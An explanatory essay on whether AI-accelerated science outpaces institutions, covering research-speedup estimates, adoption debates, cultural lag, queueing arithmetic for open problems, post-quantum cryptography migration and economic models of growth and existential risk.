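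Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much more researchers could gain. Its economists classified about 207,000 research sessions from August and September, surveyed 528 researchers and put the results into an economic model. They estimated that existing AI, if fully used, could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours on a new study, with a median of 38%. In the model, this roughly doubled output in statistics and computer science. The formula gives about the same result, since a tool that instantly did 38% of the work would make research 1.6 times faster, and one that did 52% would make it 2.1 times faster. If AI did every non-physical step, output in those two fields would rise in the model to 15 or 16 times its present level. Gains in biology and chemistry are lower because of laboratory work. The economists present these figures as scenarios that follow from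 their assumptions, not as forecasts.

Researchers' own estimates can be higher. In a summer pilot run by OpenAI, scientists thought the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in that programme and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. A scientist who now writes a paper in half the time may overlook how much of the year still goes on experiments. The participants also chose to enrol, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

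AI companies have gone further in automating their own research. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Its researchers ran more experiments each than ever before, though they also had much more computing power. Somebody had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but the rate varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen puts it at 79% for checking training runs, far higher than for complex coding.

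These figures don't measure how fast OpenAI's research is advancing overall. The company expects overall progress to lag behind them because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Computing power also limits progress. Many people at OpenAI have the impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but that is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

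Most of this evidence, including all the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, concerns general-purpose models, which often work as agents. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues covers both general and specialised models. They found that scientists use general models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones to make predictions and to generate or classify data in a particular field. The two kinds complement each other, so specialised models alone would probably save less time than the survey suggests. Separate narrow tools for coding and writing could fill some of the gap, but people would have to do more of the work of connecting them.

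### How quickly people adopt what researchers invent

Faster research changes little outside the laboratory until people use the results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", think this will limit the pace of change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan distinguishes between inventing methods, developing products and spreading them through society, and sees limits on the speed of each stage. Organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology, as factories did with electricity.

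Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution about adopting new tools can be sensible. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

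*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis predictor, but one study had already found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to decide. The AI Futures Project also expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and thinks these adopters matter most.

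Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how quickly AI can learn from experience. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers could not safely expand road tests all at once. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently from experience would not need decades either. That may be right about future AI in general, but it gives less reason to think that narrow tools will soon learn so well. Faster learning also would not shorten a drug trial, in which researchers have to wait for the patients' bodies to respond.

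AI adoption was still uneven in 2026. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations, but more than half of the scientists they surveyed did not use it every day. Scientific use was also geographically concentrated and rose with the size of a country's scientific workforce.

For narrow tools, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. The AI Futures Project says AI has spread rapidly because it is general and resembles people, so a doctor or lawyer can consult it like a colleague. A specialised predictor has neither advantage, and somebody has to buy it, install it and train the staff. The AI Futures Project also expects fast change mainly because it thinks AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years and become far more capable than people, which is ruled out in a scenario without general AI.

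But products made with the tools can spread quickly even if the tools themselves do not. If one chemical company uses a design tool to develop a pesticide, thousands of farmers can spray it without using AI. The company still needs a factory and official approval, but it may already have a suitable factory and know the approval process. A trading firm can start using new software the same day. A few fast users may be enough to create a danger, even though the economic gains from a technology depend largely on the average user.

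### A reasonable range of speeds

For technology as a whole, the scenario can reasonably assume progress at 1.5 to 3 times the present pace for about a decade. The lower figure is slightly above the speedup scientists report today and close to what Anthropic's model implies for a typical study if researchers make full use of existing AI. The upper figure requires tools to cover around 70% of research work, to keep improving as discoveries get harder, and to produce things that people adopt. This range is a judgement, and a long delay in adoption could keep the actual pace below it.

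Mathematics and some kinds of software could advance five to ten times faster, while the development of medicines that need long trials might not even double in speed. Narrow tools are unlikely to speed up all of technology tenfold, though that scenario is useful for testing how institutions would cope in an extreme case. Smaller speed-ups could still cause trouble. A regulator who now has three years between product generations would have two years if technology moved 1.5 times as fast, and only one if it moved three times as fast.

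## What it means for institutions to fall behind

Institutional lag is the time between the arrival of a technology's effects and a working response by laws, organisations, markets or norms. When the time between product generations shrinks from three years to one, a regulator falls behind only if it takes more than a year to respond. The response can be a new statute, but insurers may also refuse to cover a dangerous product, a profession may change its habits, or a court may find that an existing rule already covers the problem.

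Lag differs from handling time, which is the length of the whole response. Suppose a safety standard takes six years to write and put into force, and the product goes on sale four years after the work begins. The handling time is six years, but the lag is two. A society that started early enough would have no lag, however long its response took.

### Cultural lag, the dilemma of control and the pacing problem

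The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in 1922. He separated material culture, such as houses, factories and machines, from non-material culture, such as customs, beliefs, laws and governments. He called the part of non-material culture that adjusts people's lives to material conditions "adaptive culture". He argued that in modern times material conditions usually change first, and that for a while people go on living by rules that suited the earlier conditions.

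Ogburn's main test was the treatment of injured workers in the United States. Accidents were few on farms and in small workshops, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Machine industry made accidents common, while judges developed defences that protected employers. A worker who had accepted the ordinary risks of the job or been careless could lose the case, as could one whose accident was caused by a fellow worker. Workers' compensation laws, which pay the injured almost automatically, began to take effect in the states only around 1910, and nearly all the highly industrialised states had them by the end of 1915. Ogburn thought the country had needed such laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, so he put the lag at about half a century.

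Ogburn also tried to estimate the harm caused by the delay. Nobody had counted the early accidents, so he applied the rates of the 1910s to the earlier workforce. This gave about 300,000 men killed in industrial jobs between 1870 and 1910, and nine million disabled for four weeks or more. He expected that compensation laws would have prevented many of these accidents, because employers who have to pay for injuries try harder to avoid them.

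The beginning of this lag is harder to date than its end, because Ogburn had to decide when the United States should have acted. The sociologist C. Wright Mills later objected that people who speak of cultural lag present such opinions as statements about a sequence in time. The objection also applies to institutional lag, because anyone who measures it has to decide what would have counted as a working response, and people with different values will get different numbers.

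In 1980 David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described a different difficulty. While a technology is young, people could control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Because of this dilemma, even an alert and competent government may act late. Rapid adoption makes the problem worse, since people may depend on a product before there is good evidence of its harms. Collingridge therefore favoured choices that are easy to reverse, such as keeping several technical options open or building many small plants instead of a few very large ones.

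The pacing problem is narrower because it concerns only law. Thierer (2018) defines it in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* as the notion that innovation is increasingly outpacing laws and regulations. Collingridge's dilemma is a distinct problem, though Thierer treats it as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem with an implied recommendation to control technologies while they are young. A parliament that could pass any law in a day would still face the dilemma, because it would not know which law to pass. A gridlocked parliament can also fall behind when everybody knows what it should do.

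Lawyers who write about the pacing problem also tend to conflate several complaints. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) distinguishes regulatory lag, which is a process, from a gap, where the law is silent, and from an obsolete rule, which still applies but no longer works well. Salvador reviewed 62 works that call laws obsolete and concluded that a rule becomes obsolete when changed circumstances falsify its assumptions, making it less likely to have mostly good effects. People may stop obeying the rule, or obey it without achieving what the lawmaker wanted. Its purpose may have disappeared, or it may have begun to do harm. For instance, California's legal presumptions about who is a child's father lost much of their justification once laboratories could test paternity. About a third of the 62 works never mention technology as a cause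 of legal change, so new technology is only one cause of obsolescence.

A new pesticide could raise all of these problems. Farmers might spray it out of habit on the same schedule as the old product, even though it stays in the soil much longer (cultural lag). Evidence that it harms bees might appear only after most farms had come to depend on it (Collingridge's dilemma). The approvals statute might still require tests only of single chemicals years after everyone had agreed that mixtures were the danger (the pacing problem). Better advice would help change farmers' habits, and a small, closely monitored first release would help reveal harm earlier, but only the legislature can amend the statute.

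### Whether technology comes from outside

Talk of lag can make technology sound like something that just happens to a society. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, objects that the pacing problem is a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and then dictates how society changes. If a device's features forced changes in the law, the same device should cause the same legal upheaval wherever it appeared. Jones looked for this pattern in the history of the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones, and did not find it.

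The OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse engineered to develop cancer, was the first animal patented in the United States, where lawyers had already come to see genetic modification as a small step from earlier inventions. Canada's patent law has almost identical wording, but the Canadian Supreme Court refused to allow patents on higher animals. So the law helped determine what kind of thing the mouse was and whether anyone could build a business on it.

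Ogburn's own case gives Jones some support. Germany passed a workers' compensation law in the 1880s, and most American states waited until the 1910s, although both countries had factories full of dangerous machines. Courts struck down early American laws, including New York's general act of 1910, as unconstitutional. The machines created the need for these laws, but they don't explain why the United States took 30 years longer than Germany to pass them.

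The objection refutes the idea that a technology determines how institutions respond, but it is much weaker against the idea that responses take time. Even if a government paid for the research and wrote the patent law, its inspectors will still need some years to learn how to test the product. Most countries also have limited control over what gets invented. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad point out that states overwhelmingly rely on technology from abroad, and argue that they adopt it partly to avoid being open to attack or coercion by others. Such a state can refuse a new technology, but refusing may do it serious harm. It is therefore roughly accurate for a single ministry in a medium-sized country to treat new technology as arriving from outside, but not for all countries together, which could in principle decide to adopt fewer risky technologies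 each year.

A second criticism accepts that the law is slow but denies that this is a defect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the usual view, that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking, is "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong", and that people should worry less about the future's effect on the law than about the effect of hasty laws on the future. This is a useful warning against counting every unregulated product as a failure. If ordinary liability law already makes the seller of a faulty drone pay for the damage, the law has not fallen behind, even if no statute mentions drones. But the argument has limits, because in the workers' compensation case the old general rules failed.

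### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse convey what falling behind might feel like by imagining the inventions, discoveries and political changes of the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. People walk on the moon in 1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and some 30 newly independent states write constitutions within a single year. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if the administration had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a much riskier course.

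MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that their thought experiment proves nothing if taken literally. If every process in history had gone ten times faster, including thought, conversation and sleep, the same events would have followed in the same order, and Kennedy would have done 13 days' thinking in his 31 hours. The story is alarming only because the reader assumes that Kennedy still thinks at ordinary speed.

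In a better version of their thought experiment, technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the normal time. People would have less time to understand each development and just as much pressure to act on it, so the chance of a serious blunder would rise. This is asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but the processes for governing and absorbing it do not. Elections still happen every four or five years, children still take about 18 years to grow up, and people still learn and build trust at about the speed they always have.

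The missile crisis is still an imperfect illustration, because faster invention does not automatically make a crisis shorter. The length of a crisis depends on things like how fast missiles fly and how quickly leaders can talk to each other. The more direct effect of faster invention is that the next problem arrives before people have dealt with the last one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a fast century would be hard because human decisions would struggle to keep pace, but they do not argue that it would be worse overall than a slow one.

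### Counting the open problems

A formula from the study of queues makes this more exact. Little's law states that

*L* = *λW*

where *L* is the average number of items in a system, *λ* (lambda) is the average number that arrive per unit of time, and *W* is the average time each one stays. MathWorld gives the example of a college that admits 6,000 students a year, who stay for two years on average. It has 12,000 students. If the items are serious problems caused by new technology, then

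open problems = arrivals per year × handling time in years

Handling time here starts when a problem arrives, so it includes any years in which nobody has noticed the problem or had time to look at it.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a three-line proof that the average number of open problems equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a problem stays open. If *N* problems arrive during a period *T*, all are eventually closed, and they stay open for a combined time *A*, then the average number open is *A*/*T*, the arrival rate is *N*/*T*, and the average time open is *A*/*N*. Multiplying the last two cancels *N* and leaves *A*/*T*. The law holds because every open problem is also ageing, so the same total *A* is used to calculate both the average number open and the average wait.

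Little's law needs few assumptions. Problems may arrive in bursts, and people may deal with them in any order. Little also proves a version for a period that starts and ends with problems still open. This version counts the problems open at the start as arrivals and includes only the time each problem spends open within the period. One can also apply the law separately to classes of problems, such as chemical and financial hazards, and add the results.

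Suppose that four serious problems arise each year and each takes five years to handle. At any moment a society has 20 of them open. If ten times as many arise and handling time stays the same, it has 200. To get back to 20 it would have to handle each problem in six months. The four and the five are only illustrative, but the proportions hold for any starting point:

| Speed of arrivals | New problems a year | Open problems if each takes five years | Handling time that keeps 20 open |
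|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 20 | 5 years |
| 1.5 times | 6 | 30 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3 times | 12 | 60 | 1 year 8 months |
| 10 times | 40 | 200 | 6 months |

The second and third speeds are the ends of the range that narrow tools might plausibly produce. If everything sped up tenfold, arrivals would be ten times as frequent and handling time a tenth as long, so by the formula the length of the list would stay at 20. As Little observes, if the arrival rate is fixed, the only way to shorten the list is to shorten the wait.

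The list of open problems takes time to reach its new level. If the number of new problems jumps from four a year to 12 and each still takes exactly five years to resolve, institutions keep closing four a year for the first five years, because those problems arose before the jump. The list grows by eight a year, from 20 to 60, and then levels off. During those five years, an official who looked only at the number of problems closed would see no change.

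This assumes that institutions can work on any number of problems at once, but parliamentary time, expert staff and public attention are all limited. A society with fixed handling capacity does worse. If it can close at most five problems a year, it can keep up when four arrive each year. When 12 arrive, the backlog grows by at least seven a year without levelling off. After ten years at least 90 problems are open, and a new one joining the back of the queue would wait about 18 years. Little's law still holds over any measured period, but the handling time in it keeps growing.

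Waits lengthen well before cases arrive faster than an institution can settle them. Suppose an office handles one case at a time and can settle five a year on average, with cases arriving at random and varying randomly in difficulty. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its settlement is one year divided by the office's spare capacity, which is the number of cases it can settle in a year minus the number that arrive. That time is one year if four cases arrive annually, two years if 4.5 do, and ten years if 4.9 do, so increasing the caseload by less than a quarter makes the wait ten times as long. An office that seems to manage comfortably may be close to the point where a modest increase in the rate of new cases would swamp it.

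Ogburn described something similar to the growing list, without the algebra. He expected lags to pile up if material culture kept changing faster and faster, and thought that people might eventually sweep many of them away at once, in what "the word revolution probably describes". A later account of his work, *William Fielding Ogburn*, makes the milder point that under continual change, new lags will appear as old ones are eliminated, as in the steady list of 20.

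These sums are not forecasts. Little stresses that his law describes what has happened in a system and does not predict what will happen. Twice as much technology would not necessarily bring twice as many serious problems. Many new problems may resemble old ones, so that one rule settles a dozen of them, and new tools may help solve problems as well as create them. Counting problems also gives a misleading advertisement the same weight as a new pathogen. Officials can deal with the worst problems first, which may prevent most of the harm even if the list gets no shorter.

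A long backlog of unsolved problems is not necessarily a dangerous one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to control them, which widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The paper adds that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since safeguards may have started with plenty of margin, and that a constant gap may have been unsafe all along. Similarly, going from 20 open problems to 60 matters a great deal if any one of them could ruin a country or if they make each other worse, and much less if most are nuisances.

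### How long responses take

Some kinds of institutional response can realistically take five years. A 2009 report on rulemaking by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The office's *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (2012) found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates dangers at work, took more than seven years on average to set safety and health standards between 1981 and 2010, and 19 years for the slowest.

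These figures start when an agency takes up a problem, so they leave out any delay before that. In 1974 the government's workplace safety research institute recommended a stricter limit on silica dust, which scars the lungs. The workplace safety regulator did not issue a comprehensive silica standard until 2016. Averages of finished rules also omit rules that an agency abandoned or is still writing, which tend to be the slow ones.

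Treaties often take longer. The conference that produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973, governments adopted the text in 1982, and it came into force in 1994. Negotiators in Geneva began detailed work on a ban on chemical weapons in 1980, and the convention took effect in 1997. Even the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, the usual example of a quick success, was agreed 13 years after chemists first published the warning. A treaty also binds only the countries that join it, so it may still be far from a working response when it takes effect.

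*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with large differences between countries and between technologies. The lag partly reflects how slowly firms and households adopt new things, but it also means that institutions in most countries have usually had decades of warning before an invention affected them. Lags were shorter for newer technologies, so this warning time has been shrinking. The paper gives no evidence that treaties or regulations have become quicker to match.

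If a rule takes four to seven years and a treaty 15 to 20, institutions could manage a threefold speed-up only for problems that somebody foresaw or that existing powers already cover. Institutions also have much faster responses, such as emergency orders and product recalls, though whether they could rely on these more is a separate question. But even a fast decision can take a long time to carry out.

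### Replacing the world's encryption

Encryption is a current example of a problem that people saw coming. Much of the internet's security depends on public-key systems such as RSA, which stays secure as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do this quickly. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit replacements, and it published its first three standards in August 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

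A published standard protects nobody until people install software that uses it. In November 2024 NIST proposed to stop allowing RSA and similar systems in 2035, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set the same year as its target. On that timetable, replacement will have taken 19 years from the call for proposals and 41 from Shor's discovery. An organisation has to find every place where it uses encryption, wait for its suppliers, test the new software, and replace equipment that can't be updated. Both ends of a connection have to support the new system before either can drop the old one.

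Earlier replacements were slow too. In 2005 researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, a method of producing digital fingerprints of files. In 2022 NIST was still asking users to finish removing it by the end of 2030.

Delay matters even before anyone has a suitable quantum computer, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. If the years that data must stay secret plus the years that migration will take exceed the years until somebody can break the old encryption, some secrets will come out. A hospital that finishes migrating in 2035, nine years from now, and must protect its records for ten years after that is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2045.

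Research in this field sped up sharply in 2026, with general-purpose models doing much of the work under human direction. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for an additional US digital signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength and took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

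They could respond in a day because nobody had deployed HAWK. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change early, when its problems are usually still unknown, but this flaw was found in time. That is also a reason not to treat all faster research as bad for institutions, since reviewers' job is to find such flaws before the public depends on a system.

Breaking short RSA keys is possible but still expensive. The public record for factoring one of the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that two people working with AI coding agents raised it to 862 bits and then to 896 in September. The agents adapted existing software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines, without finding any new mathematics. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that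 many organisations with large fleets of such processors could now break 1024-bit keys. US standards stopped allowing new signatures with keys that short after 2013, more than a decade before the attack, and the usual minimum is now 2048 bits. Old devices that were not updated still use 1024-bit keys and are exposed.

The results Anthropic published on 30 November seemed more worrying at first because they concerned the replacement. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) explains that one of the four papers describes a new attack on lattice cryptography, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack would let a quantum computer solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. The Cryptography Incident Review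 Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue the move. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Experts took only days to establish that the deployed lattice standards are sound. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Assessment can apparently speed up along with discovery, at least when a few dozen specialists can do it at their desks. Installation involves millions of organisations, and no one has found a way to do it in days. If a later attack did break ML-KEM, NIST could turn to HQC, a backup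 it chose in 2025 that does not depend on lattices. But a bank that had just spent eight years installing ML-KEM would then have to replace it across its cash machines, payment terminals and suppliers.

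## Whether faster technological change is more dangerous in itself

Having many unsolved problems at once makes each year more dangerous, but a society that moves faster spends fewer years at each stage of technology. Whether faster change raises the total danger depends on which effect is larger.

### The argument for slowing down

The argument that speed is dangerous in itself has five steps:

1. Some new technologies make a catastrophe possible or more likely, as nuclear weapons did.
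2. When technology speeds up, more of them arrive each year.
3. The processes for handling them do not speed up as much, so more dangers are open at once.
4. This raises the chance of a catastrophe in any given year.
5. It therefore raises the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

If acceleration is asymmetric, faster technological change plausibly makes each year more dangerous. It does not follow that the total danger is greater, and even MacAskill and Moorhouse do not draw that conclusion. A lorry travelling at 100 kilometres an hour is more likely to crash in any given minute than one travelling at 50, but it covers the same road in half the time. If its risk per minute is less than twice as high, its journey is safer overall.

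### State risk and transition risk

State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as a society remains in a given condition. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because every year they stand ready brings new chances of a false alarm. Transition risk is danger that comes from moving to a new technology, regardless of how long the society then uses it. When a laboratory first releases an engineered microbe, much of the danger lies in the release itself. Waiting ten years would not make the release safer unless somebody used the time to learn more.

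The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses this distinction to explain the effect of slowing down. If the same advances take longer, state risk accumulates for longer, while transition risk doesn't change. A complete pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk keeps accumulating. Gan models the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, but the same reasoning applies to other technologies.

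A reader of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) compared the problem to walking or running home in the rain. State risk is like falling rain, because someone who runs spends less time getting wet. Transition risk is like drops hanging motionless in the air, because a runner would hit as many of them as a walker.

### How speed can lower the total

Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell built the best-known case against slowing down. In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard rate is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives a total, *X*, and

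probability of survival = e^(−*X*)

The formula is exponential because a society has to survive every year, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. For example, a hazard of 0.1% a year for a century gives *X* = 0.1 and a 90.5% chance of survival.

The simplest version has only state risk, so the hazard depends on the level of technology and nothing else. Each level then adds its hazard multiplied by the time society spends there:

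*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, δ(*A*) is the hazard at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which society moves through it. Doubling that speed at every level halves *X*, however dangerous the worst levels are.

Acceleration can therefore make the next decade more dangerous and still improve the chance of long-term survival, because the dangerous levels of technology begin and end sooner. Stopping is the worst choice in this version. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, a society has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again.

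The result has limits even within the model. If the hazard never falls towards zero, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually, so a temporary acceleration cannot prevent it. The result also depends on society keeping its technological gains. A boom followed by a slump back to the old path could raise the total hazard, because people would spend extra years at more dangerous levels of technology.

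Whether faster change is more dangerous also depends on the time horizon. The reader who brought up the rain noticed that, in a graph from Aschenbrenner's first draft, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the next hundred years. In conference slides also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual positions, because in their model people who care mainly about their own lifetimes may have a better case for caution than people who care about the distant future.

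### Why richer societies might be safer

So far the model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses policy for the whole of society. The planner can give up some consumption for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for the early detection of epidemics. If *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep, then

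hazard = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

In the main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard, while halving *x* cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology, kept consumption constant and spent the whole gain on safety would therefore halve its hazard.

A poor society values extra consumption highly and gives up none of it for safety, so its hazard rises as technology advances. As the society grows richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives, and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. The planner eventually starts to trade consumption for safety, and the hazard later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after similar curves for inequality and pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. The prospect of faster growth can also make policy stricter immediately,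 because a better future is worth more protection.

All this requires the value of extra consumption to diminish quickly. The parameter γ measures how quickly it diminishes, and survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with estimates from macroeconomics.

Their illustration starts in 1949 and puts the present hazard at 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and the chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. If technology advanced by ten years overnight, that chance would rise by only 0.7 percentage points, even though the jump would skip a decade of hazard. The size of this gain depends on parameters that they chose partly to make the graph clear.

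### When change itself is dangerous

Trammell explained his view of state risk in the comments under Aschenbrenner's post. A reader there expected the danger to drop sharply if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Starting from Toby Ord's estimate of roughly a 19% chance of a man-made existential catastrophe within a century, the reader suggested that a halt might cut the risk to between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied in 2020 that most of Ord's figure came from technologies that do not exist yet. He guessed that today's hazard might be 1% a century, mainly from existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and that a halt might only lower it to 0.8%. Trammell also agreed that the early model left out "experiments that might go wrong".

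The 2024 model includes them by letting the yearly hazard rise with speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The time spent on each advance falls in proportion to speed, so without any policy response the answer depends on whether ζ is above or below 1:

- **ζ below 1:** twice the speed less than doubles the yearly hazard, so acceleration lowers the total.
- **ζ equal to 1:** each experiment carries its own fixed danger, however many others are running, so speed makes no difference to the total.
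- **ζ above 1:** experiments are more dangerous together than one after another, so acceleration raises the total.

ζ equals 1 in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model and in the simplest reading of Bostrom's urn, from which humanity draws inventions without knowing which are deadly. If one of the inventions is deadly, drawing faster only brings the disaster forward. Stopping for good could prevent it, because society would never reach the later draws.

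A good policy response can change whether acceleration raises total risk. When many risky experiments run at once, the planner has more reason to spend on safety, and one precaution may cover them all. Testing sewage for new germs, for example, protects against ten laboratories as effectively as against one. In the model, acceleration with that response lowers total risk as long as ζ stays below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the main illustration. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation exaggerates this effect, since some precautions, such as protective equipment, must be bought separately for every laboratory.

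The higher limit also applies only once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety. In their illustration, that point is about 25 years away, and until then the limit is 1. They attribute the sudden start of safety policy to the equation's simple form. Even so, the reassuring result describes a society that already responds well to danger, and is little guide to one that has yet to start responding.

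### How the argument changed between 2019 and 2025

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 version, the economy divides its effort between ordinary and safety technology, and danger comes from producing consumer goods. Faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of long-term survival. But Aschenbrenner warns that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and the returns to research fall quickly. The 2024 version takes the path of technology as given, links danger directly to technology, and treats transition risk separately. In this version, a balanced acceleration usually lowers total risk unless policy fails badly or the acceleration adds danger of its own.

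*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025 revision) finds that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Society can have both more consumption and less total risk by growing faster until it reaches that rate, after which more consumption comes with more risk. There can be a definite safest rate if transition risk rises more than in proportion to the growth rate.

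People have drawn different lessons from the revision. In a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh says that faster growth can raise or reduce existential risk, depending on how it affects protection. His reading is more accurate than that of 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, which took the revision as proof that slowing down is misguided, since risk is "outrun" rather than eliminated by waiting. According to a passage from the revision that the newsletter quotes, the safest growth rate may be finite.

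### An invented example of a safest speed

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of risk combine. Suppose a certain amount of technological progress takes 100 years at today's speed. Existing dangers carry a hazard of 0.1% a year. New experiments add 0.005% a year at today's speed, and this added hazard rises with the square of the speed (ζ = 2).

At *v* times today's speed, the same progress takes 100/*v* years. Existing dangers then contribute 0.001 × 100/*v*, or 0.1/*v*. Experiments contribute 0.00005*v*² × 100/*v*, or 0.005*v*. So

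total hazard = 0.1/*v* + 0.005*v*

The last column of the table shows what happens if a backlog of unhandled problems makes the second term ten times as large:

| Speed (*v*) | Existing dangers | New experiments | Total | Total with a backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.150 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.183 |
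| 4.5 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.247 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.510 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 1.005 |

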